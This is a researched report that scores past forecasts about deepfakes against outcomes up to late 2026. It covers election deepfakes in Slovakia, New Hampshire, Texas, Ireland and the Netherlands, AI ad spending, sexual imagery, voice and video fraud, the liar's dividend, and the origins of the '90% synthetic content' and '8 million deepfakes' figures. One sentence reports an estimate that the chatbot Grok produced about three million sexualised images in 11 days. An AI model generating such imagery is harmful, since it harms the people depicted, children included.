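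Platforms hold the most direct evidence, but a lack of blocked uploads wouldn't be conclusive, because forgers who feared exposure might never have tried to post. Interviews could show whether fear deterred them. *Generative Propaganda* reported that propagandists had legal fears, which gives some support to deterrence as an explanation, though not for the United States in 2020.

Another test is whether forgers switch to deepfakes when these become cheap but the rules and the public's suspicion remain. If they do, cost and quality were the main obstacles. If they keep using crude edits, Paris and Donovan's argument looks stronger. By September 2023, two minutes of video were enough to make a convincing double, so the 2024 elections were close to such a test.

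## How did the forecasts for the elections of 2024 and 2026 fare?

By the time the 2024 campaigns began, political deepfakes were much easier to make than in 2020, and countries with about half the world's population were due to vote. Prominent people again predicted trouble, this time specifically for 2024.

### Predictions for 2024

In June 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told CNBC that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies weren't protecting people from false AI-generated content. Late that year, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. In 2024, he ran TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that gave journalists free tools for detecting deepfakes.

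In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a ranking of global risks, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, that put misinformation and disinformation first for the next two years. The Forum warned that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies" (quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*). This warning can't be scored for accuracy, because the Forum said only that the harm could happen. The ranking is almost as hard to score, because that would require comparing the harm from misinformation with the harm from wars and extreme weather, and the Forum didn't explain how to do that.

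Two consultants at FGS Global warned in April 2024 that deepfakes could decide the American election. Metaculus forecasters thought for a long time that a politician was likely to blame a loss on a deepfake.

A few researchers expected much less. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation, argued in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2023 that the fears were overblown. They wrote that people could already find far more misinformation than they wanted to read, so a larger supply would mostly compete for the same small audience. They thought more realistic fakes would add little, because forgers could already make good ones with ordinary editing and often didn't bother. They also saw little evidence that tailoring a message to each person made it much more persuasive.

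Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had made similar forecasts. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, they predicted that it wouldn't cause a tidal wave of misinformation. They later added that the main difficulty for influence campaigns is getting their material in front of people, and that AI makes the material cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

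### What the 2024 counts found

After the 2024 votes, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their forecast against the magazine *WIRED*'s database of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They judged that 39 of the uses were not meant to deceive. Campaigning was the most common honest use. In 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, candidates or supporters seemed to want better campaign material, such as a speech translated into another language. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

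They also estimated that, without AI, a fake similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

That is a tiny number for a year of elections on every continent, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the database may have missed many cases. A list kept by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, had 133 entries. Both lists count incidents, so a fake seen by ten million people counts the same as one seen by a hundred. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own forecast, and they had to judge the intentions and the costs themselves.

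Other counts gave similar results. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, catalogued about 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the US election and found that roughly 6% involved generative AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that cheapfakes were seven times as common, which would be around 42%. In Bangladesh, cheapfakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. In India, someone removed the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

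These figures include only the fakes that fact-checkers noticed, and they may have missed perfect fakes more often than crude edits of famous clips, which are easy to recognise. But for AI fakes to have outnumbered the cheapfakes in the American catalogue, fact-checkers would have had to miss more than six in every seven AI fakes, even if they caught every cheapfake.

### A recording in Slovakia and a phone call in New Hampshire

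Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023 is the best candidate for one that a deepfake decided. Two days before the vote, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Both said it was fake. Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18.0% to 22.9%.

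Exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia first, which is partly why many foreign commentators concluded that the fake recording had swung the result. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so they would already include any votes the recording had changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result therefore shows an error in the polls, not an effect of the recording.

The pre-election polls had shown a close race, so a late swing is possible. To produce the whole gap, about 2.5% of all voters would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or about twice as many to leave Progressive Slovakia for other parties or stay at home. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that the attention to one recording had obscured more important conditions, including low trust in institutions and politicians who spread falsehoods themselves. Their argument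 makes other causes plausible, but it doesn't show that the recording had no effect.

In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it would work only on people who believed the president was calling to tell them not to vote.

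Biden won the primary by more than 40 points, so the call didn't change the winner, but it may have kept some people at home. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. If there were 25,000 and one in a hundred persuaded somebody to stay at home, turnout fell by 250 votes out of more than 120,000, which is too small a loss to see in the results.

### Forecasts for the 2026 midterms

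According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans told Marist University in March 2026 that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. The 85% is the share of people who expected this, not the probability they gave it. The forecast was also easy to get right, since a single misleading AI ad would have been enough.

That June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) predicted more boldly that the midterms would be the first election cycle in which deepfakes played a significant role, and that the trend would strengthen as the vote approached. In September, Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) reported more cautiously that many candidates were using AI but that its effect on turnout was unclear. The same month, Walker's *AI is making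 it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reported that experts feared voters would also begin to doubt real material.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI ads, which made it possible to check the forecasts about the use of deepfakes. It first published its count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated it in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Raw Story's *Alarms blare as Republicans unleash tsunami of deepfaked attack ads* (2026) gives the October figures. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a higher total from the Poynter Institute.

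| Date of count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

The last two totals are probably the same count at different dates. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, gives the project's figure for the 2024 elections as $50,000. Deck describes $187 million as more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and that fits, because it is 3,740 times $50,000. If so, the extra $50 million is mostly spending from the last three weeks of the campaign, when advertising is heaviest.

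Spending may have grown less than that since 2024. In July 2023, Politico reported that a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president was spending at least $1 million to air an ad in which AI imitated Donald Trump's voice. If the 2024 figure included that ad, spending would have grown roughly 180-fold.

The project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads that disclose AI use, and having its staff look for signs of AI. It calls its totals an undercount because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI, and 69% of the ads it had found by September had no disclosure. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the share without disclosure was more than 70% in October.

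The totals overstate spending on deepfakes, though, because they include every ad known to be "generated or enhanced" with AI. An ad with a synthetic landscape counts as much as one that fakes an opponent's speech. Most of the money also went on showing the ads rather than making them. Even $187 million is less than 3% of the $7 billion that all advertisers had spent by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

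Republican candidates and groups accounted for 88% of the spending counted in October, and Deck attributes 90% of the ads in the final count to groups affiliated with the party. Democratic strategists told Shuham they were avoiding such ads because they expected voters to care more about authenticity. One Democratic training group taught campaigns not to make fake videos of opponents.

### The most deepfaked candidate won

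James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, was one of the main targets of deepfakes in 2026. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad in which a synthetic Talarico stood in front of a Texas flag and called radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) notes that he never filmed it. In June, a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, ran an AI ad that showed him in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the group's AI ads received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Impressions count how often an ad appeared on a screen, not how many people saw it.

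Both ads are deepfakes, but only the first could easily pass for a real recording. The second is closer to a cartoon, although viewers who know it is synthetic may still believe what it implies about his views. A count of deepfakes can therefore support a forecast that people would use them, but not necessarily a forecast that they would deceive viewers.

Talarico, who won in November, answered with his own ads. In one, he walked among televisions showing the Republican ads and denied their claims. Another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI".

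*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, came out after the vote. An election result is not enough to justify that headline. Republicans had suffered heavy losses across the country, so without the deepfakes Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they backfired. Advertisers also spent far more on other ads than on the AI ads. *2026 Elections* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that they spent over $112 million on the Texas race in just under three weeks of September, nearly as much as the project's total for AI advertising nationwide up to mid-October.

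The Republican strategists Javaid interviewed argued that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. That could be true, but people who have just lost after paying for AI ads also have a motive to say it.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

Two elections in October 2025 show that a candidate's victory or defeat is weak evidence of how much a deepfake targeting them mattered. Days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin imitating the national broadcaster, RTÉ, appeared to show the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was close to the scenario Danielle Citron had described to Congress in 2019, in which a realistic fake is released too late to be fully corrected. The bulletin was plausible because another candidate had withdrawn earlier that month. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote.

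In the Netherlands, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right party ran a Facebook page that posted AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the Green–Labour alliance. Some showed him under arrest. Wilders apologised shortly before the vote. Timmermans's alliance then fell from 25 seats to 20 and he resigned as leader, but Wilders's party fell from 37 to 26.

Neither Connolly's victory nor Timmermans's defeat shows whether deepfakes work, because Connolly had been well ahead in the polls and Dutch voters had many other reasons for their choices.

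### How small an effect could anyone see?

A deepfake's effect on an election is the difference between the actual result and the result if nobody had released the deepfake. Researchers can't observe that second result, so they have to estimate it, and polls can detect only large effects.

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people before a deepfake appears and another 1,000 afterwards. Chance alone will make the two results differ. For a candidate with about half the vote, the smallest change that the polls would detect four times in five, at the normal 95% standard of statistical significance, is about 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of people in each poll. The same formula works for an experiment in which *n* people see a deepfake and *n* others don't.

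| People in each poll or group | Smallest change usually detected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 40,000 | 1.0 point |

Two ordinary polls, one taken before a deepfake spread and one after, would often miss a four-point drop in a candidate's support, which is more than enough to lose a close race. Even if the polls showed a drop, researchers couldn't separate the deepfake's effect from that of a debate held the same week. In an experiment, they can isolate that effect by choosing at random who sees the deepfake.

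The effects to look for are probably small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ordinary political ads on about 34,000 Americans in 59 experiments. On average, seeing an ad changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and changed the share who intended to vote for the candidate by 0.7 percentage points. By the formula above, an experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.7 percentage points, though researchers need fewer if they also ask about people's views beforehand.

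Experiments with deepfakes have mostly measured belief or attitudes and not votes:

- Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed more than 5,700 Americans reports of invented political scandals. Nearly half believed the deepfake videos, but about as many believed the same story as audio or text.
- Tom Dobber and colleagues showed a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat to some of their 278 participants. Those who saw it liked the politician less, but their opinion of his party hardly changed.
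- Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of the Obama video that Jordan Peele helped make. The misleading versions didn't deceive more people than the full one, but they left more people unsure what to believe.

The first experiment supports Simon, Altay and Mercier, since the video format added little to the lie's effect. The second shows that a deepfake can damage its target, but with about 139 people in each group, it could reliably detect only fairly large effects. It also measured attitudes immediately, so it doesn't show whether the damage would last until people voted. All three experiments used older deepfakes, and better ones might persuade more people.

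An AI ad affects the overall vote less than it affects its viewers, because not every voter sees it. If half of voters saw an ad and it moved 0.7% of those viewers, it would shift the vote by about 0.35 points. That wouldn't have changed the result in Slovakia, where the gap was almost five points, but it could decide a nearly tied race.

Asking voters directly doesn't help much. *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a Scripps News poll from October. People who were completely fooled can't report it because they don't know it, while others may count a moment's confusion as being fooled. The poll is evidence that many voters saw ads they found hard to judge, but it doesn't show that 43% believed a false claim or changed their vote. In November 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the effectiveness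 of AI in elections among the fundamental open questions.

### Use, deception and results

Forecasts that deepfakes would be widely used were premature for 2024 but correct for 2026. Forecasts that AI fakes would make up most of the deception in 2024 were wrong, because cheapfakes, which are made without AI, were far more common. No count from 2026 compares the two, so forecasts about deception that year are harder to judge. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided any of these elections, though an effect of a percentage point or less could have gone unnoticed.

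| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: AI fakes will help make the elections "a mess" | June 2023 | 2024 | No stated threshold | Unscorable |
| Kapoor and Narayanan: LLaMA won't cause a wave of misinformation | 2023 | None | No sign of one | Right |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: fears about AI are overblown, read as a claim about its share of misinformation | October 2023 | None | About 6% in the American catalogue for 2024 | Right |
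| Etzioni: a "tsunami", read as heavy use of AI in campaigns | Late 2023 | November 2024 | Heavy use in 2026 | Too soon, by two years |
| The same, read as AI fakes making up most misinformation | Late 2023 | November 2024 | About 6% | Not borne out |
| World Economic Forum: misinformation is the most severe risk | January 2024 | Two years | No way to compare it with other risks | Unscorable |
| FGS Global consultants: deepfakes "could" decide the US election | April 2024 | November 2024 | "Could" fits any outcome | Unscorable |
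| Marist respondents: AI content will spread misinformation about the midterms | March 2026 | November 2026 | AI ads promoted false claims about Talarico | Right |
| Washington Examiner: deepfakes will play a significant role, read as use | June 2026 | November 2026 | Spending rose to $187 million | Right |
| The same, read as changing who won a race | June 2026 | November 2026 | No known case | Not borne out |
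| Experts cited by Walker: voters will doubt real material | September 2026 | November 2026 | No comparable measurements from before and after | Unscorable |
| Democratic strategists: AI ads will backfire | October 2026 | November 2026 | Talarico won, but the cause is unknown | Unscorable |

After the 2024 votes, Kapoor and Narayanan also said they didn't expect better technology to make AI disinformation more effective, because people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe. That forecast is still unresolved. The rise in spending doesn't refute it, since campaigns often pay for things that don't work, but it does weaken their point that disinformation doesn't need AI. An impersonator can imitate Biden on the phone for a few hundred dollars, but without AI, the Republican committee would have needed a near-perfect double of Talarico.

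### What 2026 adds to the argument about warnings

Campaigns used deepfakes in the 2026 election even though the public had heard years of warnings and at least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne. Meneses, who found two states with such laws in 2020, argued that warnings and the rules that followed them had helped keep malicious deepfakes out of that year's election. Their use in 2026 suggests that warnings and rules were not the main reason.

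But many of the rules were weak. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that by then "a lot of the damage" would already have happened. A bill that would have made Texan campaigns disclose AI in their ads failed to become law in 2025 (Texas Tribune, 2026). These rules didn't prevent deepfakes in 2026, but stricter ones might have.

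The rival explanation, that forgers didn't need deepfakes because simpler tricks already worked, also looks incomplete, because those tricks were still available in 2026, when advertisers spent heavily on AI. The price of the tools can't explain the timing either, since the tools needed only a two-minute clip by September 2023 and AI advertising was still rare a year later. Better quality fits the dates more closely, because the first good evidence that an ordinary product could make convincing video from text comes from 2025.

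Fear of embarrassment may have held campaigns back in 2024 too. In a poll that Shuham cites, about nine in ten likely voters called it "completely unacceptable" to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, even with a disclosure. Once several well-known groups had openly released such videos, others could expect less of a scandal. If so, the warnings delayed political deepfakes by a few years, but mainly among people who cared about their reputations. The 2026 ads came mostly from parties and political groups that didn't need to hide, so they are a poor test of whether warnings deter anonymous forgers.

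## Which other harms did forecasters foresee or miss?

The harm from deepfakes is better documented outside elections, though elections took up much of the public debate. In April 2021, Nina Schick, author of the 2020 book *Deepfakes*, named nonconsensual pornography and doubt about real recordings as harms that had already arrived (80,000 Hours' *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). Fraud has since joined them. EDMO's *Weekly Pulse 23 April* (2026), a bulletin on disinformation in Europe, quotes the journalist Jack Brewster, who wrote that people had braced for AI's impact on elections but that it had gone "predominantly commercial".

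### Sexual imagery

The first deepfakes were pornographic, so warnings about sexual imagery described something that was already happening. Samantha Cole wrote the first press report on deepfakes in December 2017, and a month later she reported that people were making fake pornography of their friends and classmates. In June 2019, Danielle Citron told Adam Schiff's committee about Rana Ayyub, the Indian journalist whose face appeared in a fake pornographic video. That autumn, Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it had counted online were pornographic.

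Others treated pornography mainly as the starting point for deepfakes. *Deep Fakes* called pornographers "early adopters" and predicted that malicious uses would spread far beyond pornography "sooner rather than later". The prediction was right, but sexual deepfakes also kept increasing, which forecasters discussed much less.

Much of the growth came from still pictures of people who weren't famous. Schick described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that turned a single photograph of a clothed woman into a nude image. The researcher Henry Ajder investigated the bot in 2020 and found more than 100,000 such images on public channels, including some of children.

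The number of deepfake videos on public websites grew more slowly than early figures suggested. Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, counted 85,047 in December 2020, and Europol repeated Sensity's finding that the number was doubling every six months. At that rate, there would have been about 11 million by mid-2024. Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform* gives a campaign group's count of just over 276,000 sexual deepfakes on the most popular deepfake sites at about that time. The two counts covered different sites, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-fold gap.

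Recent figures show a much larger problem with images and with material showing children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Neither figure is a count of deepfakes, because some of the people shown may not exist and some adults may have consented.

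*Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), a page that the security company DeepStrike updated in November 2026, reports that the detection company Resemble AI verified 821 deepfake attacks from news reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 137 (17%) involved sexual imagery made without consent. The difference from Deeptrace's 96% doesn't mean that the problem has shrunk, because Deeptrace counted videos and Resemble AI counted attacks that reached the news. One attack can involve thousands of images, and many victims never go public.

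British police figures are of little help in measuring sexual deepfakes. When a member of parliament asked in December 2025 how many reports of them the police had recorded, the minister referred to statistics on threats to share intimate photographs or films, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). In another answer published by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office explained that crime statistics record the underlying offence and not whether a deepfake was involved. This may change, because creating or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent became an offence in February 2026, according to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*.

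### Fraud by voice and face

Chesney and Citron also predicted in *Deep Fakes* that individuals and businesses would face "novel forms of exploitation". In 2019, the year their article came out, a British energy company lost about €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its parent company. The company's insurer blamed AI voice software, although the public evidence doesn't prove that the caller used it.

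In August 2020, researchers at University College London published a study in which 31 experts ranked 20 crimes that AI could assist over the next 15 years. Fake audio and video came first. Europol's *Facing reality?* cites the study as ranking deepfakes among the biggest threats "faced by society today", which is a much broader claim. Europol also reported that researchers expected criminals to use deepfakes more in the coming years, and described a case in which a cloned voice persuaded an employee to transfer $35 million.

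Later frauds used faces as well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is a deepfake and what are the different types* (2024) describes a victim in China who handed over $600,000 during what seemed to be a video call with a friend. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million after joining a video call with convincing fakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

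Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the Arup video in advance from public recordings. If so, the fraud didn't need software that could hold a conversation. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) predicted that scammers would move from fixed videos to avatars that respond in real time. He didn't specify how common these avatars would be.

Fraud also requires less realism than a political smear. The forger has to convince only one person, who usually has no reason to be suspicious and is under pressure to act quickly. Nobody else examines the fake until the money is gone. Khalil argues that the decisive failure is usually in the business process, such as letting someone approve a large payment without calling back on a known number. This helps explain how fraudsters could use a cloned voice to steal $35 million before voice clones passed as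 human in experiments.

Resemble AI's figures for 2025, which Khalil also reports, include 1,567 incidents and more than $1.28 billion in losses. More than 80% of the incidents had no published loss, so the whole sum comes from at most about 310 of them. The total is therefore a minimum, and a few large cases could make up most of it. Resemble AI's figures are also a poor basis for measuring growth, because its count for the third quarter of 2025 alone, as given in Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics*, is 2,031 incidents, more than its count for the whole year. The annual figure covers "unique" incidents, so the quarterly one may have included duplicates.

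The Deloitte Center for Financial Services forecast that fraud losses from generative AI in the United States would reach $40 billion by 2027, according to Longterm Wiki. That is over 30 times the losses Resemble AI found worldwide in 2025. But Deloitte's figure covers fraud with any kind of generative AI, including fake text, and Resemble AI counted only published losses. Even when the forecast comes due in 2027, it will be hard to score unless someone starts recording which frauds involve AI.

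### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for a harm that requires no deepfake. Once people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a real one can say it is fake and avoid the consequences. They argued that the benefit to liars would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so warnings could make the problem worse. They circulated a draft of their article in 2018, before the best-known early cases.

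People often cite a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, as the first example of the liar's dividend. The video was probably genuine, but a rival called it a deepfake shortly before a coup attempt. In Chesney and Citron's account, the person in the recording gains from such doubt, whereas Bongo was hurt by it. The episode is therefore good evidence that people had begun to doubt real footage, but weak evidence that liars profit. It also doesn't show that the video caused the coup attempt, since Bongo had already been ill and out of the country for months.

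A case from 2020 has the same limitation. Schick told 80,000 Hours about Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican congressional candidate who published a 23-page report arguing that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake. Heartstrong claimed that someone had put Floyd's face onto a former basketball player's body. Few people noticed at the time, but Schick thought such a claim might find believers by 2024, 2028 or 2030.

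The case of Palanivel Thiagarajan, then the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, is closer to the original idea. In April 2023, two recordings appeared in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He called the recordings fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site *Rest of World* disagreed about the first but considered the second authentic. The government moved him to a less powerful ministry within weeks, so the denial brought him little visible benefit.

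In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. President Trump said it was probably made with AI, although his press office had already indicated that it was real and showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. Gizmodo's *2025 Was the Year I Couldn't Believe My Eyes* describes Trump as relying on the liar's dividend. The case shows that a head of government was willing to try the tactic, but not whether it works, because there was no scandal to escape.

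In 2024, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults that tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. Participants learned about a politician's scandal from either a written report or a video. Some then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation, while others saw an apology or no response. Some of the false claims stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, and others blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

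Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of both parties when the evidence was a written report. They also worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims were largely ineffective when the evidence was a video. Neither kind reduced participants' general trust in the media.

The result for video counts against the original forecast, which was about recordings. The dividend appeared for written reports, where deepfakes are irrelevant, since politicians could deny such reports long before 2017. But the researchers ran the experiments before ordinary products could make convincing video from a written prompt, and Chesney and Citron had predicted that the dividend would grow with public awareness, so the same experiments might have different results in 2026. Outside an experiment, journalists and opponents also check denials, which could make them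 less effective than the results for text suggest.

### Would 90% of online content be synthetic?

The most widely repeated forecast of volume is that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. Most people who repeat it credit Europol, but Europol took it from Schick's book. Schick gives a narrower version in *We need to talk about data*, an article from around 2020. The article reports that "some experts" expected 90% of online *video* to be synthetic within five to seven years, and concedes that this may be "an ambitious estimate".

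Schick's article doesn't name the experts. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video software company Synthesia, may have been one of them. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting in about 2020 that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick has advised Synthesia, according to *Nina Schick*, a biography on the website of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. None of this proves that the figure came from Riparbelli, but if it did, a forecast widely attributed to a police agency began with someone who would profit if it came true. The same biography gives the date in Schick's book as 2030, not 2026.

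Europol wrote in 2022 that experts estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be" synthetic by 2026. The article's doubts about the figure and its restriction to video were gone. Later writers removed Europol's caution as well:

- Futurism's headline, which Harrison, in *Experts*, repeats, was that 90% of online content "will be" AI-generated by 2026.
- A writer at ZINE used the figure and then looked for its origin after a reader questioned it. The writer found Futurism, then Europol, and concluded that Europol was "not a shabby source".
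- *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026* (2025) attributed the forecast to the European Union and called it "remarkably prescient".

In May 2024, the Norwegian fact-checkers at Faktisk rated the claim "not verifiable", according to CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks.

The best available measurement is far below 90%. The Brussels Times' *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows* reports that the marketing firm Graphite used detection software on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about 52% of new ones. *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026* considers this estimate a success for the forecast. The original claim was about video, for which only a small sample is available. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21%, to be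 AI-generated.

Neither sample represents all online content, which also includes photographs, comments and private posts. But if "online content" means everything on the internet, simple arithmetic is enough to make the forecast implausible. People made nearly everything published before 2022, so AI would have had to produce nine times as much as people had ever put online.

On a very loose reading, the 90% forecast may be too low for photographs. Europol defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated" using AI, and modern phones use machine learning to process almost every photograph they take, which could count as manipulation. The wording also makes the forecast impossible to refute, because "may" and "as much as 90%" are compatible with any lower share. If it is read as a prediction that AI would generate roughly 90% of content, it has not come true.

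### Were 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025?

The other well-known figure is 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure was itself a forecast. In May 2023, *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023) reported an estimate by DeepMedia, a company developing detectors, that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media that year. Context later reported that "at least 500,000" had been shared.

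The figure of 8 million appeared in the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, which called it "projected" and gave no source or method. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* covered the document in about February 2025. On 5 February 2026, the government's announcement about intimate deepfakes described 8 million as "estimated to have been shared". Two weeks later, its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated that around 8 million "were shared", although nobody had published a count since the projection.

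Other people attributed the number to additional sources. Ben Colman, who runs a detection company, called the original web page a "UK government study" in *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*. Lyu credited the estimate to DeepStrike, but Khalil now explains on DeepStrike's own page that it had only repeated the British government's number. Bright Defense credits DeepMedia "via Reuters", although the Reuters article contains only the 500,000 figure. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes the 8 million to "government figures". A reader who finds all of these could easily believe that several organisations had measured the same thing.

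Lyu also describes annual growth as "nearing 900%". But going from 500,000 to 8 million in two years is a 16-fold increase, which averages fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth.

Sensity had earlier found that deepfake videos were doubling every six months. At that rate, DeepMedia's 500,000 would grow sixteenfold in two years, to exactly 8 million. The government hasn't published its calculation, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the projection combined DeepMedia's forecast for 2023 with Sensity's growth rate from 2020, which was for mostly pornographic videos and had probably already slowed.

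The true number could be much higher or lower. DeepMedia counted only videos and voices, while the government's definition of a deepfake includes images. If Grok alone produced around three million sexualised images in 11 days, 8 million may be far too low once a year's images are counted. Khalil writes that no authoritative system counts every deepfake on the internet, so the forecast can't be scored.

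The table gives verdicts on the main forecasts about these harms and about volume.

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron: malicious uses will spread far beyond pornography | 2019 | "Sooner rather than later" | Fraud and political attacks | Right |
| Chesney and Citron: individuals and businesses will face new exploitation | 2019 | None | Arup lost about $25 million | Right |
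| Chesney and Citron: the liar's dividend, read as people trying it | 2019 | None | Trump blamed AI for a real video | Right |
| The same, read as denials working against video | 2019 | None | Largely ineffective in experiments | Not borne out |
| University College London's experts: fakes are the most serious AI crime threat | August 2020 | About 2035 | No common measure of seriousness | Unscorable |
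| Europol: criminals will use deepfakes more | 2022 | "Coming years" | Many more documented frauds | Right |
| Deloitte: $40 billion in US fraud losses from generative AI | By 2025 | 2027 | No comparable official total | Not yet due |
| Lyu: scammers will use real-time avatars | December 2025 | 2026 | No stated threshold | Unscorable |
| Schick's experts: 90% of online video will be synthetic | About 2020 | 2025 to 2027 | 21% in one small YouTube sample | Not yet due |
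| Riparbelli: 95% of internet content will be AI-generated | About 2020 | 2025 | About half of new English articles | Not borne out |
| Europol: 90% of online content, read as roughly that share | 2022 | 2026 | About half of new English articles | Not borne out |
| The same, as worded ("as much as", "may") | 2022 | 2026 | Fits any lower share | Unscorable |
| DeepMedia: 500,000 video and voice deepfakes | May 2023 | 2023 | No count | Unscorable |
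| UK government: 8 million deepfakes | About February 2025 | 2025 | No count | Unscorable |

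## Which forecasting habits went with error?

The 70 deepfake forecasts scored so far received 85 verdicts, because 13 of them got different verdicts on different readings. The table counts each reading once, includes Rebecca Crootof's bet and the FBI's 2021 notice, and leaves out four forecasts that are not yet due. A forecast counts as dated if it has a definite deadline or period, not just a phrase such as "soon".

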